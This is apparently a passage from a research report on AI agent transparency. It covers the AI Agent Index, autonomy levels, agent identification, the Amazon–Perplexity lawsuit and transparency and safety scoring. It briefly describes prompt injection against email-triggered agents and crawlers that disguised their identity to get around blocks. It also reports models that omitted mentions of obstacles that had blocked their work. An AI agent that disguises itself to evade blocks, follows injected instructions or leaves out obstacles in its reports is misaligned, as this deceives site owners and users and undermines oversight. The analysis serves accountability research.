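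The audit stayed secret for more than seven months after the launch, so customers could not consider it when deciding whether to give Comet access to their email. They also could not compare its findings with the prompt injection weakness that Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported in 2025. It is not known how many of the other 22 agents with no information on outside testing have a similar unpublished report.

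### American and Chinese developers

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between countries. Of the 30 agents, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. The other four come from Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for only one of the five Chinese agents, from Z.ai, and compliance standards for only one. Their chart shows safety frameworks for 16 of the 21 American agents (76%) and compliance standards for 20 (95%).

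The figures for safety frameworks are inconsistent, unlike the compliance figures. The chart shows 40% for Chinese agents, or two out of five, but its caption and the text of the paper both give one. The chart's three groups also add up to 21 agents with a framework, but the paper elsewhere lists 15 agents that refer to one and 10 that have no documentation of any. The chart probably counts any relevant note in the field, including some for agents that the team left out of the 15.

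A few large companies also raise the American share, because a company's framework is counted once for every agent it sells. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make 10 of the 21 American agents. If all 10 have a framework on record, then only 6 of the other 11 do, or 55%. That is still well above the Chinese figure of one in five, but with only five Chinese agents, one more document would raise that figure by 20 percentage points.

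Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese developers may follow safety practices and standards without documenting them publicly. To avoid missing documents because of language, they had two native Chinese speakers review the coverage, including frameworks published only in Mandarin. The gap in public documents is therefore probably real, at least for these five products.

The gap may not reflect a difference in care. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession, and FedRAMP, another standard the team looked for, is for cloud suppliers to the US government. A company that sells mainly in China has little reason to pay for either. Also, two of the five Chinese agents, from Alibaba and ByteDance, are at least partly open-source. When people run such software on their own computers, there may be no hosted service for an auditor to examine.

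None of this explains the lack of safety frameworks or test results, which any company could publish. Some Chinese developers have released research papers on how well their agents operate computers, so they do publish technical work. Outsiders seem to know less about the safety of these five agents than about that of most American ones. Finding out whether the agents are less safe would require testing them.

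### Why the two editions do not give a trend

The figures in the two editions don't support the conclusion that developers have become more open about safety or more secretive about code, although they change in those directions. The share of agents with a public safety policy or framework rises from 19% to 50%, and the share with internal safety results rises from 7.5% to 17%. The share with open code falls from 49% to 23%, if one counts the seven agents in the 2025 edition whose framework or harness is open-source.

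The biggest problem is that the editions cover different kinds of developers. More than a quarter of the systems in the 2024 edition were academic projects, which nearly always release their code. The 2025 edition favours products that are widely searched for or come from large companies, and 10 of its 30 agents are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, compared with about six of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition.

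A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all six of those systems had a safety policy in 2024. Then 7 of the other 61 did, or about 11%. Now suppose that a new catalogue has 10 agents from the three companies and 20 from everyone else, and that each group has policies at the same rate as before. All 10 would have a policy, along with about 2 of the 20. The share would be roughly 41%, more than double the original 19%. The assumption about the six systems may be slightly off, but most of the apparent improvement could plausibly come from the choice of agents.

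The rules for entry also changed. The first edition included agents that specialise in software engineering, scientific research or robotics, while the second requires an agent to be capable of general-purpose work. Casper and colleagues used their discretion to include some systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3, whereas Staufer and colleagues exclude limited pre-releases. The first edition left out IBM's watsonx because it was not clearly more agentic than an ordinary chatbot, but the second includes watsonx Orchestrate. IBM may well have improved its product between editions, but the example shows how little the two lists have in common.

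Even similar fields differ between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, annotators recorded any "safety and/or responsibility policies", while the 2025 field is for a safety or trust framework. For internal tests, the 2025 instructions distinguish between testing the agent and testing only the model, which the 2024 template did not spell out. A developer could therefore publish the same document in both years and have it recorded differently.

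In both editions, published safety tests are rare, and a few large companies produce most of them. This pattern is more believable because the two samples are so different, but it doesn't show whether disclosure is improving. Measuring that would require reviewing the same 30 products again, using the same eight fields and the same rule about when a test of the model counts as a test of the agent.

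## How much autonomy and access do the catalogued agents have?

The 2025 AI Agent Index has fuller information on how agents work than on how well their developers tested them. Staufer and colleagues recorded how much each agent does on its own, which tools it can use, and how it identifies itself to people and websites. Their figures describe the products as of 31 December 2025. Developers can change permissions and tools with a software update, so the figures are a better guide to the range of designs than to any one product in late 2026.

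### Autonomy by type of agent

The Index's autonomy scale describes the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) or observer (L5). An operator directs the agent, while an observer only watches it. Most agents cover several levels.

| Type of agent | Usual autonomy | Typical way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1 to L3 | Carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next message |
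| Browser | L4 to L5 | Clicks, types and moves between web pages until the task is finished |
| Enterprise, during design | L1 to L2 | A customer lays out the steps, often on a visual canvas |
| Enterprise, once running | L3 to L5 | An event starts the agent, often with nobody present |

The range for chat agents is only a general tendency. Within that group, Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4 and Claude Code at L1 to L4. They put "deep research" modes, which search the web at length, at L3 to L5. They warn that people may not anticipate when a request in a familiar chat window will lead to real actions on a website.

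How much damage an agent can do depends on its access as well as its autonomy. An L5 agent that only summarises news can do less damage than an L3 agent with access to a bank account.

An example illustrates the split within enterprise agents. Suppose a furniture shop wants an agent to handle complaints. An employee opens the agent builder and specifies that when an email reaches the complaints address, the model should read it, look up the order, refund the customer if the item arrived broken, and reply. The employee may choose every step (L1) or work from a draft that the platform's own AI proposes (L2). Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms offer this kind of help.

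The employee then switches the agent on. While the staff are asleep, a customer emails to say that a table has arrived with a broken leg. The email starts the agent, which finds the order, issues the refund and replies to the customer. The agent is at L5, but it would be at L4 if the employee had made refunds wait for a manager's approval.

Anyone who knows the address can also start this agent. A stranger could send it a prompt injection, and no employee would read the message first.

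Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents can be triggered by such events and run without human involvement: Glean, Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit. The true number is probably higher, because the list omits HubSpot's Breeze, which they rate L5 when a change in a customer's data triggers it.

### What the agents can reach

All five browser agents can click, type and navigate on web pages, which could give them access to any account the user has logged in to. Four command-line agents can edit files and run commands on a computer. Eight of the 13 enterprise agents connect to customer relationship management software, where they can update records. Enterprise agents tend to have a narrower range of actions than the others, but a wrong change to a thousand customer records could still be expensive.

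Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for adding tools. According to the website that Casper and colleagues started for the Index, these include 12 of the 13 enterprise agents, which leaves 8 of the 17 chat and browser agents. The enterprise agent without recorded support is evidently Browser Use, but its entry contradicts itself on this point, so the total should arguably be 21.

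Many developers promote their own connectors over open MCP servers, so an agent without MCP may still have wide access.

### Approvals, activity records and stop controls

Developers mostly require approval for actions they consider risky. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. The browser agents that ask for approval do so only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Five agents, including ChatGPT Agent, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, have a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live.

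An agent that asks before every command gives its user many chances to catch a mistake, but the user may soon start approving requests without reading them. Asking only before payments is less tiresome, but the agent could then send an embarrassing email without approval.

Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions and the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task. Another six show only a summary of the reasoning, without the individual tool calls. A summary can help a user follow the plan, but a user needs the tool calls to find out which file an agent deleted.

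For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. This gap matters because these agents often work when nobody is watching. If the furniture shop's agent refunded an undamaged table overnight, the trace of that run might be the only way to find out why.

Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They don't say which of these applies to the other six. Undocumented controls may still exist, and someone who runs Alibaba's open-source agent on their own computer can presumably close the program.

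Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw an agent from service. The furniture shop might then have to halt its delivery agent to stop a run of mistaken refunds.

### How agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this to their customers, so the furniture shop would have to decide whether its replies mention the agent. Only three agents support watermarks in the media they generate.

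Websites can also have trouble identifying agents. A browser sends each site a user-agent string, which is a short text naming the software that made the request. Any program can send Chrome's string, so a site can be more certain by also checking whether the request comes from a network address the developer has published. The developers of seven agents publish both stable strings and address ranges.

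Six agents use user-agent strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local network addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. An agent that runs on someone's laptop will normally use that person's internet connection, so the address is not necessarily a disguise. The developer can still choose a user-agent string that names the agent.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 to offer stronger proof, by signing its web requests. In outline, this works as follows:

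1. OpenAI creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. When ChatGPT Agent requests a web page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from details of that request, and attaches it.
3. The website uses the public key to check the signature against the request. The check fails if someone used a different key or changed the signed details on the way.
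4. If the check succeeds, the site knows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent and can decide whether to serve it.

Anyone can copy a user-agent string in seconds, but producing a valid signature requires the private key. Signing also makes it easier to establish afterwards what an agent did. A signature doesn't show that the agent is safe or that its user has good intentions, and it helps a site only if the site checks it.

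### The dispute over robots.txt

Robots.txt is a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but it cannot block them. Developers of six agents say that their crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages, follow it. For 16 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) or how the agent gets web pages.

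The main disagreement is over visits that a person has requested. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone, so rules for crawlers should not apply. This argument has some merit, because robots.txt was designed for crawlers and a person who opens the same page in Chrome does not consult it.

The argument is weaker as a defence of hiding what the visitor is. A human assistant who phones a shop can say who they are calling for, and the shop can then decline to deal with them. Staufer and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic identifiers to get around blocks. Perplexity publishes names for its declared visitors, but blocking those names does not stop a crawler that doesn't use them.

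Site owners have responded with longer lists of unwelcome bots and new contract terms. In August 2025, Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). An independent analyst who spotted the change thought that Amazon wanted to keep its data out of AI training, which is a separate concern from agents making purchases for customers.

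Amazon announced an Agent Policy for companies that sell through its site, with requirements for automated software and AI agents from 4 March 2026. The Decoder reports that the shopping platform Shopify introduced a "Robots & Agent policy" to restrict unauthorised collection of data from its merchants' websites. The Decoder also describes complaints that Amazon's own AI shopping tool lists other shops' products without their permission. Amazon says those shops can opt out by email, though it wants other companies' agents to respect a shop's decision about whether to take part.

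### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to Judge Smith (2026) in the later appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Comet's agent shopped there anyway, without a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

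Amazon sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) on 31 October, telling it to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon sued in November in a federal court in Northern California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law, both of which are mainly laws against hacking.

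On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that the judge treated Amazon's refusal as decisive even where the customer had given permission. Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

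The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop on its own, and that Perplexity is responsible for what the agent does because its servers direct it. Smith sided with Perplexity. In Smith's view, the law punishes a person or company that accesses a computer without authorisation, and the agent, however advanced, is a tool that the user uses to enter Amazon's site. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary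 customers to criminal liability.

The court was not much impressed by Amazon's evidence of security risks either. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes it more cautiously as potentially giving AI developers some protection. That caution seems right because Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in the two laws and to the evidence in this case. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.

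The ruling also shows that a high autonomy rating does not determine who is legally responsible. Staufer and colleagues rate Comet at L4 to L5, levels at which the user does little once a task has begun, yet the court attributed the agent's visits to the user.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

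According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts a statement Perplexity made to the judges. This could matter a good deal if the statement was about how Comet connects to Amazon, since the August ruling rested on that.

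Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta that is too new for the 2025 Index. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon told customers who sent Muse to its site that an unauthorised agent was breaking the site's conditions, so it can evidently detect some agents that don't identify themselves. Companies therefore still disagreed in late 2026 about whether agents should identify themselves, and the dispute now involved much larger companies than Perplexity.

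### Dependence on three model families

Staufer and colleagues report that almost all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This is a slight overstatement, because they also say that Chinese developers, who make five of the agents, run their own models. Another ten agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which use their own models. The other 15 come from companies such as HubSpot, Salesforce and Perplexity, and most of these depend mainly on a model that another company controls.

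If one of the three suppliers has an outage, agents from many companies could stop working at the same time. A price rise would affect them all too. A safety regression, in which a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one, could be harder to notice. For example, if an update made a model more likely to follow instructions hidden in emails, the furniture shop's complaints agent could become easier to attack even though neither the shop nor the platform had changed anything.

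Nine enterprise agents let customers choose between models from different suppliers, so customers depend less on any one company. HubSpot's Breeze selects a model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. Being able to switch is most useful during an outage or after a price rise. It protects less against prompt injection, because some attacks work on several models. Customers who switch would also need to test the agent again.

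The agents' reliance on a few models also helps safety testers, who can learn about much of the market by examining those models. But a weakness in a shared model may be harmless in one agent and serious in another. To trace such a weakness, a catalogue would need to record which model version each agent runs on and when that changes. An annual snapshot can't do this for products that change models between editions.

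## What happens when developers are scored on transparency?

Most of the catalogued agents run on models from a few companies, and researchers have been scoring several of those companies on transparency since 2023. The AI Agent Index gives no scores, so the best evidence on how developers respond to scoring comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its results suggest that scoring can lead companies to publish more, but also that a company's score depends heavily on how much work it puts into answering.

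### How a company earns a point

Wan and colleagues score each company on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles misuse.

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. The indicator on web crawling is a simple example. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, published by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows how IBM earned the point in 2025:

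1. The question is what the company's crawler is called and how website owners can opt out, if the company collects data by crawling the web.
2. To earn the point, a company has to give the name and the opt-out method, including whether and how the crawler follows robots.txt.
3. The sample answer names a crawler and links to a page about opting out.
4. IBM answered that it often uses the name IBMCrawlerBot and that sites can opt out through robots.txt.
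5. The scorers accepted the answer, and IBM got the point.

The point is for disclosure, so a company that openly admitted to ignoring robots.txt could apparently earn it too.

Some rules are fairly lenient. In the 2024 edition, IBM earned a point for the size of its training data by reporting 2.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). The rule required only one significant figure. Since 2025, a company can also earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does, so a score of 95 doesn't mean that outsiders have 95 new facts.

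The indicators also count equally, whatever their importance. A company earns as much for disclosing a roadmap of future products as for publishing the results of risk tests when the model comes out. In 2025, nine of the 13 companies earned the point for the roadmap, and only four earned the point for the test results.

### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The companies, the indicators and the method of collecting information all changed over those years, so the averages alone don't show that companies became more transparent and then less so.

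Most of the fall in the average score came from a change in which companies were scored. Nine companies received scores in both 2024 and 2025, and their average fell by 6.1 points, compared with 17 points for the index as a whole. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged about 63. The four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

A change in how the reports were compiled explains part of the remaining fall. In 2024, all nine companies wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. The other seven companies' scores fell by only 1.9 points on average, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

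Six companies have scores for all three years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) than in their table, but only the table's scores are consistent with their published average.

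The first two columns are easier to compare than the last two, because the team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. For 2025, it kept only nine of them unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made several existing ones stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it trained for, so a company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could lose points.

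But some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that, on indicators that did not change, companies withheld information in 2025 that they had given in 2024. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta still named the type of chip it used but not how many. These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the 17-point fall, though they don't show how common it is.

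The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. The 2026 journal article by Wan and colleagues reports the same study, not a new round of scores.

### What a high score takes

The clearest evidence that scoring changes behaviour comes from 2024, when the team first asked companies to write their own reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha, about half of their points came from this new information.

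Some of the disclosures took little effort. Several companies earned points by confirming that they had not used human labour to create training data. But several also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, which outsiders can otherwise only estimate.

Wan and colleagues say the 2025 edition also led some companies to disclose how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House such protection had published nothing about their methods by the end of 2024. In 2025, 8 of the 13 scored companies described theirs. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the index's effect precisely.

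IBM disclosed more than any other company. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and gave a breakdown. Writer was the only other company to give a comparable figure. IBM clearly wrote its answers with the scoring in mind, since they closely follow the format of the sample answers. This is less of a concern because the rules required specific facts, and readers got them.

IBM had good reasons to make the effort. It sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what is in a model before building on it. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the score and the 23-point lead over the next company. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure than its rivals, since a $10 million model probably contains fewer valuable secrets than one that cost far more.

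Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scoring. Readers can check this claim because the team publishes the reports and its reasons for each point.

A high transparency score for a company's model may be a poor guide to the agents the company sells. IBM is open about Granite, but the AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop IBM's watsonx agent.

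#### Effort and willingness

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the six that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Part of the gap is because a company can disclose things outsiders could not find, such as how it organises its staff. For 59% of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

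The companies that take part may also be more open to begin with. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on inherently public material, such as downloadable code or terms of use, which the researchers could find without the companies' help. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in overall scores, so effort probably explains much of the overall difference, although six indicators are limited evidence.

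The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers scored six of the others anyway because of their importance, but ten companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, got no score. Declining protected these ten from a bad result more reliably than publishing empty documents would have. One company said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so.

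#### The large companies in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one.

This is plausible, but the five companies also have similar reasons for secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and companies that spend heavily on computing may regard the details as a competitive advantage. Google argued that exact computing figures could help others reverse-engineer its models. The five scored considerably lower than the other eight companies on disclosing what goes into a model, and slightly higher on disclosing how people use it. A company with a large legal and policy staff can earn many of the points for use by writing policies,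 without revealing how it builds its models.

#### Open models and open companies

A company can let anyone download its model and still disclose little about it. The five developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters can be downloaded, averaged 50 points in 2025, compared with 35 for the other eight. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference, since the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30. Writer, which did not release its model's weights, scored 72.

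Researchers who download a model can test it themselves, which is often more useful than anything its developer writes, but the download doesn't show what data the developer used or which tests the model failed before release.

### Grading safety by expert judgement

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade how companies handle safety as well as what they disclose. The latest edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies.

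The institute's staff use public sources and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

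Eight companies appear in both indexes. The numbers in the last column are averages on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) |
| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) |

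The ninth company, Z.ai, received a D- (0.88). The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence, but OpenAI's average is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

The same three companies lead both lists, but DeepSeek's transparency and safety scores differ widely. It scored slightly higher than Meta on transparency, largely because it described its model and the computing behind it. But the safety panel failed it in four of the six domains, and it has not published a safety framework.

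Experts can also consider things that yes-or-no indicators miss. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. A company that earns a transparency point for publishing the risk levels at which it would act could keep that point after making the promised action much weaker. The panel also found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

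The disadvantage is that readers can't check the grades in the same way. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much the experts disagreed or which facts decided a result. Some of the indicators are also questionable as measures of safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company could reasonably decline either. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, nobody can tell how much these two affected the grades.

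Of the institute's 37 indicators, 35 were also in the previous edition, so its trend is easier to interpret than the transparency index's. Of the eight companies graded both times, one improved, three kept the same grade and four did worse. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may have contributed to the lower grades.

Cooperation is uneven here too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition.

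### The argument over scoring agents

Both of these indexes score companies, so neither can distinguish a well-documented agent from a poorly documented one by the same developer. The AI Agent Index already has much of the information needed to score agents individually. Its researchers worry that developers would game the scores, and they draw on research on greenwashing, in which companies publicise flattering facts about their environmental record and leave out the rest. An agent's developer could do the same by publishing a short safety policy and a list of tests without results.

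The transparency index gives some support to this fear. In 2025, eight companies listed the measures they had taken to make their models safer, but only three published evidence on how well the measures worked. A list takes less work to produce than evidence, yet each earned one point. Wan and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers by making their rules stricter, which probably helped but also made the scores harder to compare with earlier years. Anyone who scored agents would face the same choice between stricter rules and comparable scores whenever developers learned to satisfy the existing rules.

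The argument for scores is that they attract attention and allow comparison. A score is much easier to put in a headline than a catalogue entry of 45 separate notes. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise put profit first. Axios covered its grades, and newspapers covered the first transparency index, which also influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

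Even if the researchers refuse to publish scores, anyone can count the filled safety fields in the AI Agent Index and publish a product ranking. If the researchers leave scoring to others, they lose the chance to decide what should count.

#### How weights can reverse a ranking

Any total depends on how much each part counts. Suppose that researchers give two imaginary agents marks out of ten in three areas:

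| | Product documentation | Described safeguards | Published test results | Average, equal weights | Average, test results doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, Agent A wins because of its excellent manuals. If test results count *w* times as much as each of the other areas, Agent A's total is 15 + 2*w* and Agent B's is 10 + 6*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 1.25, so Agent B wins when test results count over 25% more than each of the other areas.

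Weighting every indicator equally is also a choice, and areas with more indicators can still count for more in the total score. The transparency index has 12 indicators on how companies acquire data and five on risks, each worth one point, so data acquisition counts more than twice as much as risks.

When two companies have close scores, their order can easily depend on how much each category counts. Z.ai leads Alibaba 0.88 to 0.87 in the AI Safety Index, but Alibaba has the better governance grade. If governance counted for somewhat more, the two would probably swap places. Readers should treat such companies as tied.

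#### Scoring behaviour

Another option is to score agents on their behaviour. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst. Their developers, however, scored higher on average than other developers in the transparency index, so a buyer who treated openness as a sign of safe behaviour could choose badly. The comparison is rough, because the two projects cover different models and are a year apart.

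An agent's behaviour is harder to fake than its developer's documents, though developers may still tune their products to a known test. Tests also can't show whether a company has a plan for serious incidents or a way for outsiders to report flaws. An agent score would need both tests and documents, and separate results would be more useful than a single total.

The AI Agent Index would also have trouble producing fair disclosure scores at present. Few developers responded to its draft entries, and companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored about twice as high as those that didn't. A ranking of the 30 agents could therefore measure which developers respond to requests. The AI Agent Index could start by publishing a few demanding yes-or-no results for each agent, such as whether an outside organisation has tested the finished product and published its findings.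 A developer would struggle to meet that criterion with a policy document, and readers could check the answer themselves.

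## What should a safety document about an agent contain?

A safety document about an agent should describe the finished product: its model, tools, permissions and safeguards, how well they worked together in tests, and who ran the tests. Most existing formats describe something narrower, such as a dataset or a model. Only a few of the catalogued agents have their own published safety evaluations, and even the detailed report on ChatGPT Agent leaves out a figure that the agent's customers would want.

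### From datasheets to evaluation cards

In electronics, a component comes with a datasheet that lists its properties and limits. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a set of questions for people who compile data for AI. The questions cover why the dataset was created, how it was collected and what it should not be used for. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gives a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results, with the results broken down by groups of people where that matters. One of their example cards gives error rates by age and gender for a model that detects smiles in photos.

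Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) proposed the "system card" as a scorecard for auditing AI systems used in public decisions, but AI companies now use the term for reports on their own releases. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording expert knowledge in a form that AI systems can use, describes system cards as extending model cards to cover the risks of a whole deployed system. However, many companies name their system cards after models, so the title doesn't reliably indicate what they tested.

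Two proposals from 2025 cover how tests should be reported. *Audit Cards*, whose authors include Staufer and Casper of the AI Agent Index, lists six kinds of context that reports should include, among them who the auditors were, what access they had and how they protected the integrity of the process. Most of the evaluation reports the team examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest. Dhar and colleagues' *EvalCards* is a standard format for evaluation results, meant to make them easier to reproduce and understand.

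| Document | Question it answers | What it leaves out for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What is in the data, and how did people collect it? | Everything that happens after training |
| Model card | What is the model for, and how well does it perform? | Tools, permissions and the product's safeguards |
| System card | Which risks did the developer find, and what did it do about them? | Often, how each product built on the model behaves |
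| Audit card | Who ran the tests, and with what access? | A description of the product itself |
| EvalCard | What did the evaluation measure, and how? | What the agent is allowed to do in everyday use |

Even with a good template, developers may leave out information that readers need. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left blank the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A reader worried about safety would probably turn first to the sections on limitations and evaluation. The study predates most of today's agents, but the AI Agent Index later found much the same preference for describing a product over testing it.

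### Why a model's document is not enough

A product's own instructions can change how its model behaves. OpenAI offers its November 2026 models in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and directly to programmers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Another company could build an agent on the same model without such instructions and get a less honest product.

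Safeguards can differ even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A refusal rate for one could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

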